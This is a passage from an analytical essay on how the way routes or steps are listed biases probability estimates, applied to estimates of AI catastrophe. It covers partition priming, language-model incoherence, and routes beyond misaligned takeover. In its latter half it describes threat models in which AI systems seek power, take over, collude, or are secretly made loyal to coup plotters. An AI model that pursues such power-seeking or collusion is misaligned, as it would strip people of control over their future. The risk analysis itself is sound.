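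The full tree had seven main branches: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged on each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. This second group should have put every case from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they raised that category by only half the amount needed. If the missing causes accounted for 40 cases in 100, for example, the mechanics would have put 20 of them under "all other problems" and blamed the other 20 on causes still in the tree. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

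*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laypeople, had a similar result. People who knew more about the subject adjusted more for the missing branches, but still not enough. So even an expert who reads a list of routes to a catastrophe will probably put too little probability on the routes it leaves out.

Fischhoff and colleagues also altered the tree without removing anything. Adding more detail beneath the branches made little difference, but when they split one branch into two, people attributed more of the failures to the causes it covered. Those causes were the same either way, so at least one of the two answers was wrong. We can't tell which, or assume that the longer list gave the more accurate answer, because the experiment compared people's answers with one another and not with the repair records of real cars.

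### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

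P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

In ordinary probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In support theory they need not. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The parts can have more support than the whole because naming them brings to mind things that the general description did not. Suppose that "an electrical fault" and "any other fault" each have a support of 3, so a driver gives each a probability of 50%. The driver then considers the battery and the starter motor separately and finds a support of 2 for each. Electrical faults now have 4 out of 7, or 57%, although the driver has learned nothing new about the car. This unpacking effect also lowers the judged probability of an electrical fault when the driver instead splits "any other fault" into named parts.

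Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects. The sum of the parts also exceeded the whole by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, meaning how many cases in a group are of a certain kind. The mechanics were judging frequencies, but a catastrophe that can happen only once has no frequency, so lists of routes to it may distort people's answers even more.

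If there are only two descriptions, the formula makes their probabilities add up to 100%, however poor the evidence behind them. Tversky and Koehler found that people's judgments did add up in such cases. The popular check that the probabilities of an event and its absence add up to 100% is therefore almost useless. A forecaster who gives catastrophe 5% and its absence 95% passes this check, but might also give five named routes to catastrophe 3% each, or 15% in total. For the same reason, we can't learn much from Carlsmith getting a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe when he turned his argument around.

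Listing more routes to a catastrophe tends to raise its estimated probability, while listing more steps that must all occur tends to lower it. Suppose a forecaster never gives any single step or route a probability below 1% or above 99%. The forecaster's estimate can then be at most 37% for a chain of 100 steps, but must be at least 63% for a list of 100 independent routes. Someone can therefore push the estimate down by asking for every step the catastrophe requires, or up by asking for every way it could happen.

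### The pull toward equal shares

People's answers can also change when nothing new is added to the list. In 2003, the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the next week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (it happens or it doesn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

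Someone with no information might reasonably give every possibility the same probability. Fox and Rottenstreich called this starting point the ignorance prior and argued that it depends on how the wording divides up the possibilities. Ding and Feldman (2025) report in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* that 49% of people who saw the one-of-many wording in the first experiment gave exactly the equal-share answer, such as one in seven for Sunday, compared with 19% of those who saw the happens-or-not wording.

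Fox and Rottenstreich found the same tendency when people had relevant information about the case. They described a company that would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and quoted a letter recommending one of them as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40% with the happens-or-not wording and 23% with the one-of-many wording.

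Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested the idea on the methods that professionals use to collect probabilities from experts, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They proposed that a person starts with equal probabilities for all the listed categories, then adjusts them toward what he or she believes, but not far enough. They ran five studies:

- Study 1 showed that judged probabilities depended on the categories when the possibilities were separate events.
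- Study 2 showed the same for a continuous quantity, where an analyst has to divide a range of values into intervals.
- Studies 3 and 4 showed that the bias was smaller in people who knew more about the subject.
- Study 5 showed that leading experts in decision analysis were also susceptible.

Study 5 is the most awkward for people who estimate risks, because the experts in it advise others on how to assign probabilities, and knowing how to do this evidently does not remove the bias.

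A simple way to write the idea is as a weighted average. If there are n categories and the person puts weight w on equal shares, then

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief.

Suppose someone's real belief in one category is 10% and the weight on equal shares is 0.3. With three categories, the judged probability is 0.3 × 33.3% + 0.7 × 10%, or 17%. With eight categories and the same belief, it is 0.3 × 12.5% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 11%.

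The differences are larger when the list divides one side of a question more finely than the other. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, again with a weight of 0.3 on equal shares.

| Categories offered | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophe and five kinds of good outcome | 8.5% |
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 18.5% |
| Five kinds of catastrophe and one "no catastrophe" | 28.5% |

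The pull also affects how people divide a risk among its causes. For example, a survey that splits AI catastrophe into five scenarios and "other" would draw each of the six answers toward 17%.

Fox and Clemen concluded that three earlier explanations could not fully account for the results with pruned fault trees: that listed causes come to mind more easily, that people are unsure what each category covers, and that people assume the researchers listed the causes that matter. The pull toward equal shares probably can't account for everything either. When the tree shrinks from seven branches to four, the equal share of "all other problems" rises from 14% to 25%, which should increase the category's judged probability. For the category to grow by only half as much as it should, the formula above requires a weight on equal shares of more than 0.5, and about 0.68 if the missing branches accounted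 for 40 cases in 100. That is a lot of weight for mechanics, who know about cars, to put on equal shares, so they probably also forgot some of the missing causes.

### The 2025 replication

The 2003 experiments were small, with 42 to 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman repeated four of them online with 603 American adults. They published their hypotheses and main analysis plan in advance. Each participant saw all the questions in one of the two wordings.

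The table shows the average answers. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The last column, calculated from Ding and Feldman's averages, gives the weight on equal shares that would produce the difference if everyone divided the possibilities as the wording suggested.

| Event (equal share in the one-of-many wording) | Happens-or-not wording | One-of-many wording | Effect size in 2003 | Effect size in 2025 | Weight on equal shares |
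|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day (14%) | 32% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title (14%) | 28% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| IBM's shares rise most of 30 (3%) | 20% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is a weekday (71%) | 57% | 67% | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| The applicant gets a job offer (10%) | 60% | 48% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

(The 0.55 is a single estimate for the first three questions together.)

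The effect clearly held for both weather questions and the job offer, but it came close to its original size only for the job offer. In the weekday question, the equal share is five days out of seven, which is above 50%, and the one-of-many wording raised people's answers, so the wording does not simply make people give lower numbers. The lacrosse result is doubtful because one standard statistical test detected a difference and another did not. The IBM question showed no reliable difference.

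In one of the original 2003 experiments, people made a choice instead of stating a probability. They could take $10 for certain, or $50 if General Motors' shares rose more than any of the other 29 in the Dow Jones index. With the happens-or-not wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% with the other wording. The replication used IBM instead, and the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that wording changes the probabilities people state but not their choices, because the stated probabilities for the same IBM event hardly changed either. The replication also didn't pay anyone according to their choice, whereas the original paid some participants that way.

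Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful and suggested that people may be less sensitive to wording on financial questions. Another possible explanation is that the earlier questions interfered. Among participants who answered the IBM question first, the averages were 22% and 14%, though the difference met Ding and Feldman's strict threshold in only one of two tests. They thought any effect of order was probably very small.

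Many people also ignored the wording. On the happens-or-not version of the Sunday question, 19% answered within five points of 50%, while 34% answered within five points of one in seven, evidently because they had thought of the seven days themselves. The weights in the table average people whom the wording influenced with people whom it did not.

Of these questions, the job offer is the most like a risk estimate, because people had a base rate and some evidence about the particular case. The wording still changed the average by 12 percentage points. Both averages were also far above the 10% base rate, so both groups made an error much larger than the one the wording caused.

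### Random noise as a rival explanation

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by searching memory and counting the episodes in which it happened. The person misreads each episode with a small probability d. If the true share of such episodes is P, the person correctly counts P × (1 − d) of them and wrongly counts (1 − P) × d of the others, so the average estimate is

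P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d − 2dP.

If d is 10%, an event with a probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a probability of 95% gets 86%. Random mistakes raise the average estimate for a rare event because there are far more non-occurrences than occurrences to misread. Averaging many people's answers would still give 14% for the rare event.

This produces an unpacking effect even when nothing reminds people of further possibilities. Suppose that five separate routes to a disaster each have a probability of 1%. The average estimate for each route is 10.8%, so the five add up to 54%, while the average estimate for the disaster as a whole is 14%. In general, the average estimates for n separate parts add up to (n − 1) × d more than the average estimate for the whole. The estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100% on average. According to Costello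 and Watts, Tversky and Koehler needed an additional assumption to explain this.

Costello and Watts tested the model by combining judgments so that the errors should cancel. For any two events, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

In the noise model, each average estimate is (1 − 2d) times the true probability, plus d. The sum adds two of the four estimates and subtracts the other two, so the d terms cancel. The true probabilities sum to zero, and multiplying each by (1 − 2d) doesn't change that, so the average sum of the estimates should also be zero. In two experiments it was very close to zero, although the separate judgments were biased. Costello and Watts argue that if people relied on rules of thumb, there would be no reason for their errors to cancel so closely.

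The cancellation is good evidence for a regular pull on all the judgments, but not necessarily for noise. The noise formula can be rewritten as

2d × (1/2) + (1 − 2d) × P,

which is the equal-share formula for two categories with a weight of 2d. Any steady pull toward 50% would make the errors cancel, whether or not it came from misread memories. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe another theory with the same average, called the Bayesian sampler. It assumes that people imagine a few cases and, because a few cases are weak evidence, combine the result with a prior belief that may be centred on 50%. On that theory the pull is a sensible precaution and not a failure of memory.

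The questions about Sunday separate noise from the pull toward equal shares. Both wordings describe the same event, so P is the same. Costello and Watts also assume a single d for every event, so the average answers should match, but Ding and Feldman's averages were 32% and 27%. If the true probability is one in seven, d would have to be 25% for one wording and 17% for the other. Noise can explain why many parts add up to more than the whole, but noise alone can't explain why the same event gets two different answers.

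People who collect probabilities often can't tell the two apart, because they rescale the answers to add up to 100%. If the noise model is right, rescaled answers for n categories fit the equal-share formula exactly, with

w = nd / [1 + (n − 2)d].

When d is 10%, the weight is 0.27 with three categories and 0.5 with eight. A long list can therefore make the answers more equal even if nobody consciously starts from equal shares.

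### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask language models for probabilities, as in the study where models estimated how likely each flaw in a safety case was. It is easy to test whether a model's answers are consistent, because a model can answer far more questions than a person can, and an analyst can ask each question in a separate conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

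In an early test of language models, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models to judge the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and of combinations of the two. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. As with people's judgments, the sums were close to zero when they had as many positive as negative terms, and moved further from zero as that imbalance grew. The larger models were more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

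Those models are now long out of date, and later work tests a harder rule, the law of total probability, which requires a direct estimate to match the weighted average of the estimates for separate cases. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026), researchers repeatedly split a population into smaller groups and asked recent models about each group. The recombined answers often failed to match the models' direct answers about the whole population. In a detailed study in which models answered as members of various groups, the recombined answers were often closer than the direct ones to data from real people. The paper calls this pattern the macro fallacy. The direct answers apparently left out information that the models could supply when asked about the smaller groups.

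This result favours dividing questions up, but it may not apply to lists of catastrophes. An analyst can look up how many people belong to each group in a population, but has to judge the probability of each route to a catastrophe. People tend to judge the possibilities on a list as closer to equally likely than they are, and splitting the list adds more items for this bias to affect.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on questions with known answers. In one kind of question, a model reads several reports about a claim, along with each source's record of past reports, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In separate conversations, it estimates the probability that a particular source is careful, the probability of the claim if that source is careful, and the probability of the claim if that source is careless. Potash combined these three estimates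 and compared the result with the direct estimate.

The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on artificial problems that stated every probability. The gaps were largest when the evidence was given in words ("usually", "most sources are careful") and the claim was true only if several linked claims were all true. On those questions, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was as large as the difference between 50% and 69%. A chain of premises about AI catastrophe has both features, so a model's consistency on the artificial problems is weak evidence that it will be consistent about AI catastrophe.

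Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate fluctuation in the answers from persistent inconsistency. Most of GLM 5.3's inconsistency was fluctuation, which averaging would reduce, but much of Gemini 3.8 Flash's persisted across wordings. Models that reasoned longer were no more consistent.

Neither the direct answer nor the combined one was consistently more accurate. When Gemini's two answers differed widely, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was usually better, judging by average error. These results give no reason to prefer either figure from reviewers like Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, whose overall estimates were higher than the product of the probabilities they gave each step.

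### Correcting for the list

If the equal-share formula is roughly right, an analyst can use two different lists to work backward to the underlying belief. In the earlier example, a category got 17% on a list of three and 10.75% on a list of eight. The belief was the same both times, so the whole difference comes from equal shares:

w = (17 − 10.75) / (33.3 − 12.5) = 0.3.

Removing that pull gives (17% − 0.3 × 33.3%) / 0.7, or 10%. Small inconsistencies in the person's answers don't change the result much. If the person had said 12% on the longer list, the weight would be 0.24 and the belief almost 12%. But the calculation assumes that the person puts the same weight on equal shares both times and doesn't remember the first answer. It would be safer to give the two lists to different groups of similar people, as the experimenters did.

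Averaging the answers from several lists is simpler but less effective. The average of 17% and 10.75% is about 14%, still well above 10%, because both lists raised the answer. In the example about AI catastrophe, averaging the answers from the two lopsided lists gives 18.5%, the same result as asking "catastrophe or no catastrophe". Averaging makes the estimate depend less on one analyst's choice of list, but it doesn't correct the forecaster's tendency to stay close to equal shares.

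Asking about both sides of a question does not help much either. Ding and Feldman asked every participant for the probability that each event would happen and then for the probability that it would not. The wording still affected the answers, even though the two probabilities added up to about 100% for every question and wording except one (IBM with the one-of-many wording, where the total averaged 93.5%).

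Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied systems that divide a question among several language models. In one case, four components each judged the probability that the year's largest US stock-market launch by an AI startup would come from a different part of the industry. The four parts covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 250%. If each component had answered 50% with no information, the total would have been only 200%.

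Kotawala tried giving the models relevant documents, telling them that their question was one part of a larger set, and having another model combine the answers. None of these worked, and some made matters worse. A mathematical correction did work. It replaces the answers with the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the rules of probability. For a list of exclusive possibilities, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each answer so that the total is 100%. In the startup example, the correction would take 37.5 percentage points off each, provided none fell below zero. Kotawala checked the corrected forecasts against what later happened and found them more accurate for most types of question, including lists like the startup one.

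The correction depends on the list being complete. An analyst who forces the probabilities of five listed routes to add up to 100% gives any sixth route a probability of zero, and the corrected numbers look more trustworthy than the original ones. A catch-all category leaves some probability for unlisted routes, but someone still has to estimate how much, and even experienced mechanics estimated far too little.

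## Which AI catastrophes do estimates built on one route leave out?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith describes his subject as "a very specific type of worry" and says there are many other ways to worry about AI. His 5% estimate covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power against their makers' wishes and all six of his premises hold.

Carlsmith's premises leave out two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, AI does seek power, but one of the premises is wrong in some detail. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident, although nobody found it attractive to deploy. His extra "percentage point or two" was for cases like this. In the second, no AI system needs to seek power against anyone's wishes. He set these catastrophes aside from the start.

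### Catastrophes without a rogue AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI system turning on them. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example through voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because these institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people as workers and as customers.

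If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments no longer depend on people to do it. A company that insists on human decision-makers loses business to one that doesn't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Each change also makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing politics and public opinion. People might stay comfortable but lose any say in what the economy is for. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to meet their basic needs.

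Every AI system in this story may do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome. Premise 4 of Carlsmith's chain (systems seek power in unintended ways) would be false here, so the chain assigns this route no probability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who cannot afford to survive. It similarly places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

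The gradual route also has demanding conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economic pressure would also weaken the political response. That may be right, but anyone who puts a probability on this route has to judge how likely that further step is.

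A small group could also use AI to seize power, a possibility Tom Davidson and colleagues examined in 2025. A coup leader normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did their jobs and were loyal to the leader would remove this obstacle. That loyalty might be open or secretly built in. A group with sole access to the most capable systems would have a further advantage. If the AI does what the plotters ask, its power-seeking is intended, so premise 4 fails again. Premise 5 also fails, because a few people remain in charge.

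Deliberate misuse doesn't require AI that makes plans. A system that only answers questions might help someone create a biological weapon, so this kind of misuse could happen even if Carlsmith's first premise is false. However, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that arguing for extinction requires showing much more than arguing for a terrible disaster does. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why attempts to stop the disaster fail and why no group survives and recovers, even though people live in many places and in very different conditions.

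AI could make war more likely or more destructive, for instance by leaving commanders less time to check a warning or by convincing one country that its rival will soon be unbeatable. People would still decide to use the weapons, so whether the war counts as an AI catastrophe depends partly on the definition. A sensible test is whether the war would have happened without AI.

Catastrophes might also come from many AI systems interacting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which systems fail to work together, from conflict and collusion. One of its case studies is collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. A developer who tests each system alone could miss such failures. They are hard to list as a separate route, though, because they could also start a war or speed up the gradual loss of human influence.

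### How much probability lies outside the chain?

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. In two of the scenarios, AI seized control. In one of these, a single hostile system quickly took over the world, and in the other, many systems learned during training to seek influence and eventually failed catastrophically. In a third scenario, AI pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of the ones people cared about, and people permanently lost some of their influence. The remaining options were war, misuse and "other scenarios".

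The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for the catch-all. (Medians need not add up to 100%.) The averages were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for the catch-all, so the two scenarios in which AI seizes control together had about a third of the probability. The median respondent gave those two and the third scenario a combined 50%. By these researchers' judgment, an estimate that covers only takeover by misaligned AI leaves out between half and two-thirds of the risk.

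The averages are close to 17%, the equal share for a list of six, mostly because researchers with strong and different opinions cancelled one another out. Sixty-four percent of them gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one researcher who gave it 70% or more. A tendency to divide probability equally may also have contributed.

The figure for the catch-all is harder to interpret. If these researchers behaved like the mechanics with the pruned fault tree, they gave it too little probability. Some of them described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. The survey is also more than six years old, so some of what was then "other" may since have been named and written about. The respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (selected at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

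In 2023, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems from human feedback, estimated a 22% chance that AI takes over, made up of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for later systems that AI builds. He added 9% for most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for some other irreversible failure, such as a permanent dystopia. Takeover therefore accounts for slightly less than half of his total 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

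Christiano warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, and that only the 15% had much to do with his work. He also would not describe the whole 46% as risk "from AI", because he expects AI to speed up technological change in general, and part of the figure covers whatever else might go wrong during that time.

A few other people have given one figure for takeover by misaligned AI and another that includes more routes.

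| Who | Takeover by misaligned AI | Wider total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 22% | 46% | 24 points |
| A reader who replied to Christiano | 24% | 31% | 7 points |
| Lifland | 30% (Carlsmith's six premises) | 35–40% | 5–10 points |
| Adelstein | 2.6% | about 10.6% | 8 points |

The wider total for Adelstein adds the 8% he gave to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The reader's 31% leaves out another 33% that he kept for outcomes outside his categories, some of which might also be catastrophic.

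The share of the risk outside the takeover route ranges from about a seventh for Lifland's lower total to three-quarters for Adelstein. The difference between the total and takeover estimates varies less, at 5 to 10 percentage points for everyone but Christiano. Someone who thinks takeover very unlikely can still take misuse seriously, so multiplying a takeover estimate by a standard factor would be a poor way to include the other routes. But these are four people's guesses about events that don't quite match, and the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

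### Surveys that cover more than one route

People can easily end up comparing figures for different events, as surveys of larger groups show. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median equals Carlsmith's original figure, although the survey question covered every route and had no deadline. This doesn't mean the other routes add nothing, because the researchers were a different group, and the choice of group can matter far more than the choice of routes. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the same question, their mean before the event was 50.5%.

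Published lists of "p(doom)", people's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, mix routes in the same way. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the Wikipedia list is about extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. Yet the 10–25% listed for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes intentional misuse. Comparing that figure with Carlsmith's estimate could overstate how worried Amodei is about rogue AI.

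Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, separated the routes more carefully. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organizations and governments took no additional measures against them.

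| Risk | Probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

The experts gave about 17% to AI misalignment, the risk closest to the one Carlsmith estimated. So they considered several other routes about as likely, or more likely, to lead to catastrophe.

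However, a catastrophe in this survey is much smaller than an existential one. The thresholds included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Carlsmith's report puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion. A risk can be the most likely to cause $100 billion of damage and still be among the least likely to end civilization. False information might be an example. The survey is good evidence that experts worry about many routes, but we can't use it to divide a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment among them.

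Sienicki and Sienicki set out separate routes to existential catastrophe, including misalignment, harmful use, organizational failure and competition. They argue that evidence for one step on a route should not count as evidence for the whole route. They deliberately give no probabilities, and the recent study that does give them is about smaller disasters.

### Soares's criticism of the chain

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low even for the one route it covered. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the premises of the three-premise version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would arrive later than he expected. He also put "some additional probability" on catastrophes that did not quite satisfy all three premises.

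Soares did not put a number on this addition, but it could be at most 23 percentage points, since the chain already accounts for 77%. When Carlsmith asked what it included, Soares mentioned mainly the accidental release of a dangerous system, along with surprising violations of the conditions. These scenarios all come close to meeting the chain's conditions. Soares was not adding war, coups or gradual disempowerment, so his extra probability covers a different gap from the one between Christiano's 22% and 46%.

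Soares's main complaint was that the estimate looked like a case of the multiple-stage fallacy. He worried that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflected the number of steps. If every step gets a probability of 50%, six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures (4.4%).

Carlsmith's own figures don't fit this theory very well. If the number of steps drove his answer, the three-premise version should have come out much higher than the six-premise one, but both came to about 5%. This is only a weak test, because he had tried to keep the versions consistent.

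Soares then tested himself and, as he had predicted, got a lower total with six premises than with three. His six probabilities were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He was certain of the premise about incentives, so his probability that safe systems would be much harder to build should have been the same in both versions, but he said 95% the first time and 90% the second. He was choosing numbers quickly, to the nearest 5%, but a few slips of this size were enough to lower the total by eight percentage points.

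Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in splitting an argument at its natural divisions. If a hidden fact connects the steps, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, it should be its own premise. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needed a minimum of about three claims: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it in time.

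Carlsmith also doubted that his premises missed much. Almost any story in which power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and most include strong incentives and a hard technical problem. He did not think the exceptions made up anywhere near half of the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. This is a plausible answer to Soares, but it covers only the near misses. Even if he is right about those, his chain could still miss most of the risk from AI as a whole.

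Soares argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because that much damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had allowed.

### Lifland's criticism: how would the world become safe?

Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith asked how catastrophe happens rather than how safety is reached. His objection came from board games, where a good player thinks about positions from which winning is nearly assured and how to get to one. Lifland wanted forecasters to describe a state of the world in which nobody is likely to deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity, and then ask how likely people are to reach it. For example, the leading developers might slow down while safe, weaker AI systems helped to police dangerous ones and researchers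 made progress on alignment.

In principle the two approaches give the same answer, but Lifland argues that a forecaster who imagines a catastrophe tends to picture one AI system or one group of systems and forget how many developers there will be. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers each have an independent 3% chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If the developers all use similar methods, their failures will tend to occur together and the total will be lower, but it could still be many times 3%. A forecaster who asks how the world could reach a state with no such releases has to consider all 20 developers.

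Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important and that his report could have emphasized it more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task, because he would have had to consider people misusing obedient AI, mediocre futures with no obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that dangers unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent obvious catastrophes.

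Both have a point, because they want the estimate for different purposes. Carlsmith was examining one mechanism, and a question about the whole future would have obscured it. The breadth he objected to helps someone who wants the total risk. A forecaster who has to describe a safe world must consider coups and engineered pandemics, which a forecaster who starts from rogue AI may never think of.

### When routes overlap

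Adding up a probability for each route is the wrong way to correct for missing routes, because a catastrophe can belong to more than one. For example, the leader of a coup might replace the army and police with AI systems, leaving few people able to stop those systems from taking power for themselves. If one analyst estimates the risk from coups and another the risk from misaligned AI, both may count this future, and the sum would then include it twice.

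For three routes A, B and C, the correct total is

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

The subtractions remove the double counting of futures on two routes. They subtract a future on all three routes one time too many, so the last term adds it back.

Suppose there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe that involves a takeover by misaligned AI, a 4% chance of one that involves a coup and a 3% chance of one that involves a war. If every catastrophe that involved a coup or a war also involved a takeover, the total would be 6%, the largest of the three. If no future involved more than one of these routes, the total would be 13%, the sum of the three. Without knowing how the routes overlap, we can say only that the total is between 6% and 13%.

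Suppose that 2% of futures involve both a takeover and a coup, 1% a takeover and a war, and 1% a coup and a war. Each of these figures includes the 0.5% of futures that involve all three. The chance of at least one of the three is then 13% − 4% + 0.5%, or 9.5%.

An analyst can avoid the subtractions by defining the routes so that they don't overlap. Christiano did this by counting only the deaths not caused by a takeover, and then only the failures not already included. With this method, the order of the routes affects how much risk is assigned to each. If he had started with war and then counted only takeovers without a war, the total would have been the same, but takeover would have looked less important.

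With many routes, the limits can be too far apart to be useful. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, 18 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, so their sum is at least 180%. The chance of at least one catastrophe could therefore be anywhere from 21.5%, the largest single figure, to 100%. The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They warn against inferring a high overall probability from the list, because they did not ask respondents for one and the outcomes are probably correlated.

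The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how strongly the risks are correlated. Suppose there are 18 risks with a 10% chance each. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that governments are competent. If they are, none of the catastrophes can happen. If they aren't, each has a 20% chance, independently of the rest. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁸), or 49%. If all 18 risks were descriptions of the same event, it would be 10%.

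Ignoring a shared cause, which makes a risk estimate built from steps too low, therefore makes one built from alternatives too high.

Reluctance to use extreme probabilities has the same two effects. Suppose an analyst adds ten far-fetched routes to a list, each with a true probability of 0.01%, but assigns each 1% because a smaller number feels arrogant. Together the routes should add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk estimate, but they add almost 10.

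Few people list many routes to catastrophe and add up their probabilities. More often, people call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, and leave their audience with the impression that the total probability must be large. It may be, but without numbers nobody can check whether the routes are likely or distinct.

Soares gave an example that shows how the two kinds of argument are related. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy, and researchers approach the problem seriously and competently. If someone gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. (Soares said these were not his own numbers.) This chain of steps toward survival is also a list of three ways to fail, because missing any one step is enough for catastrophe.

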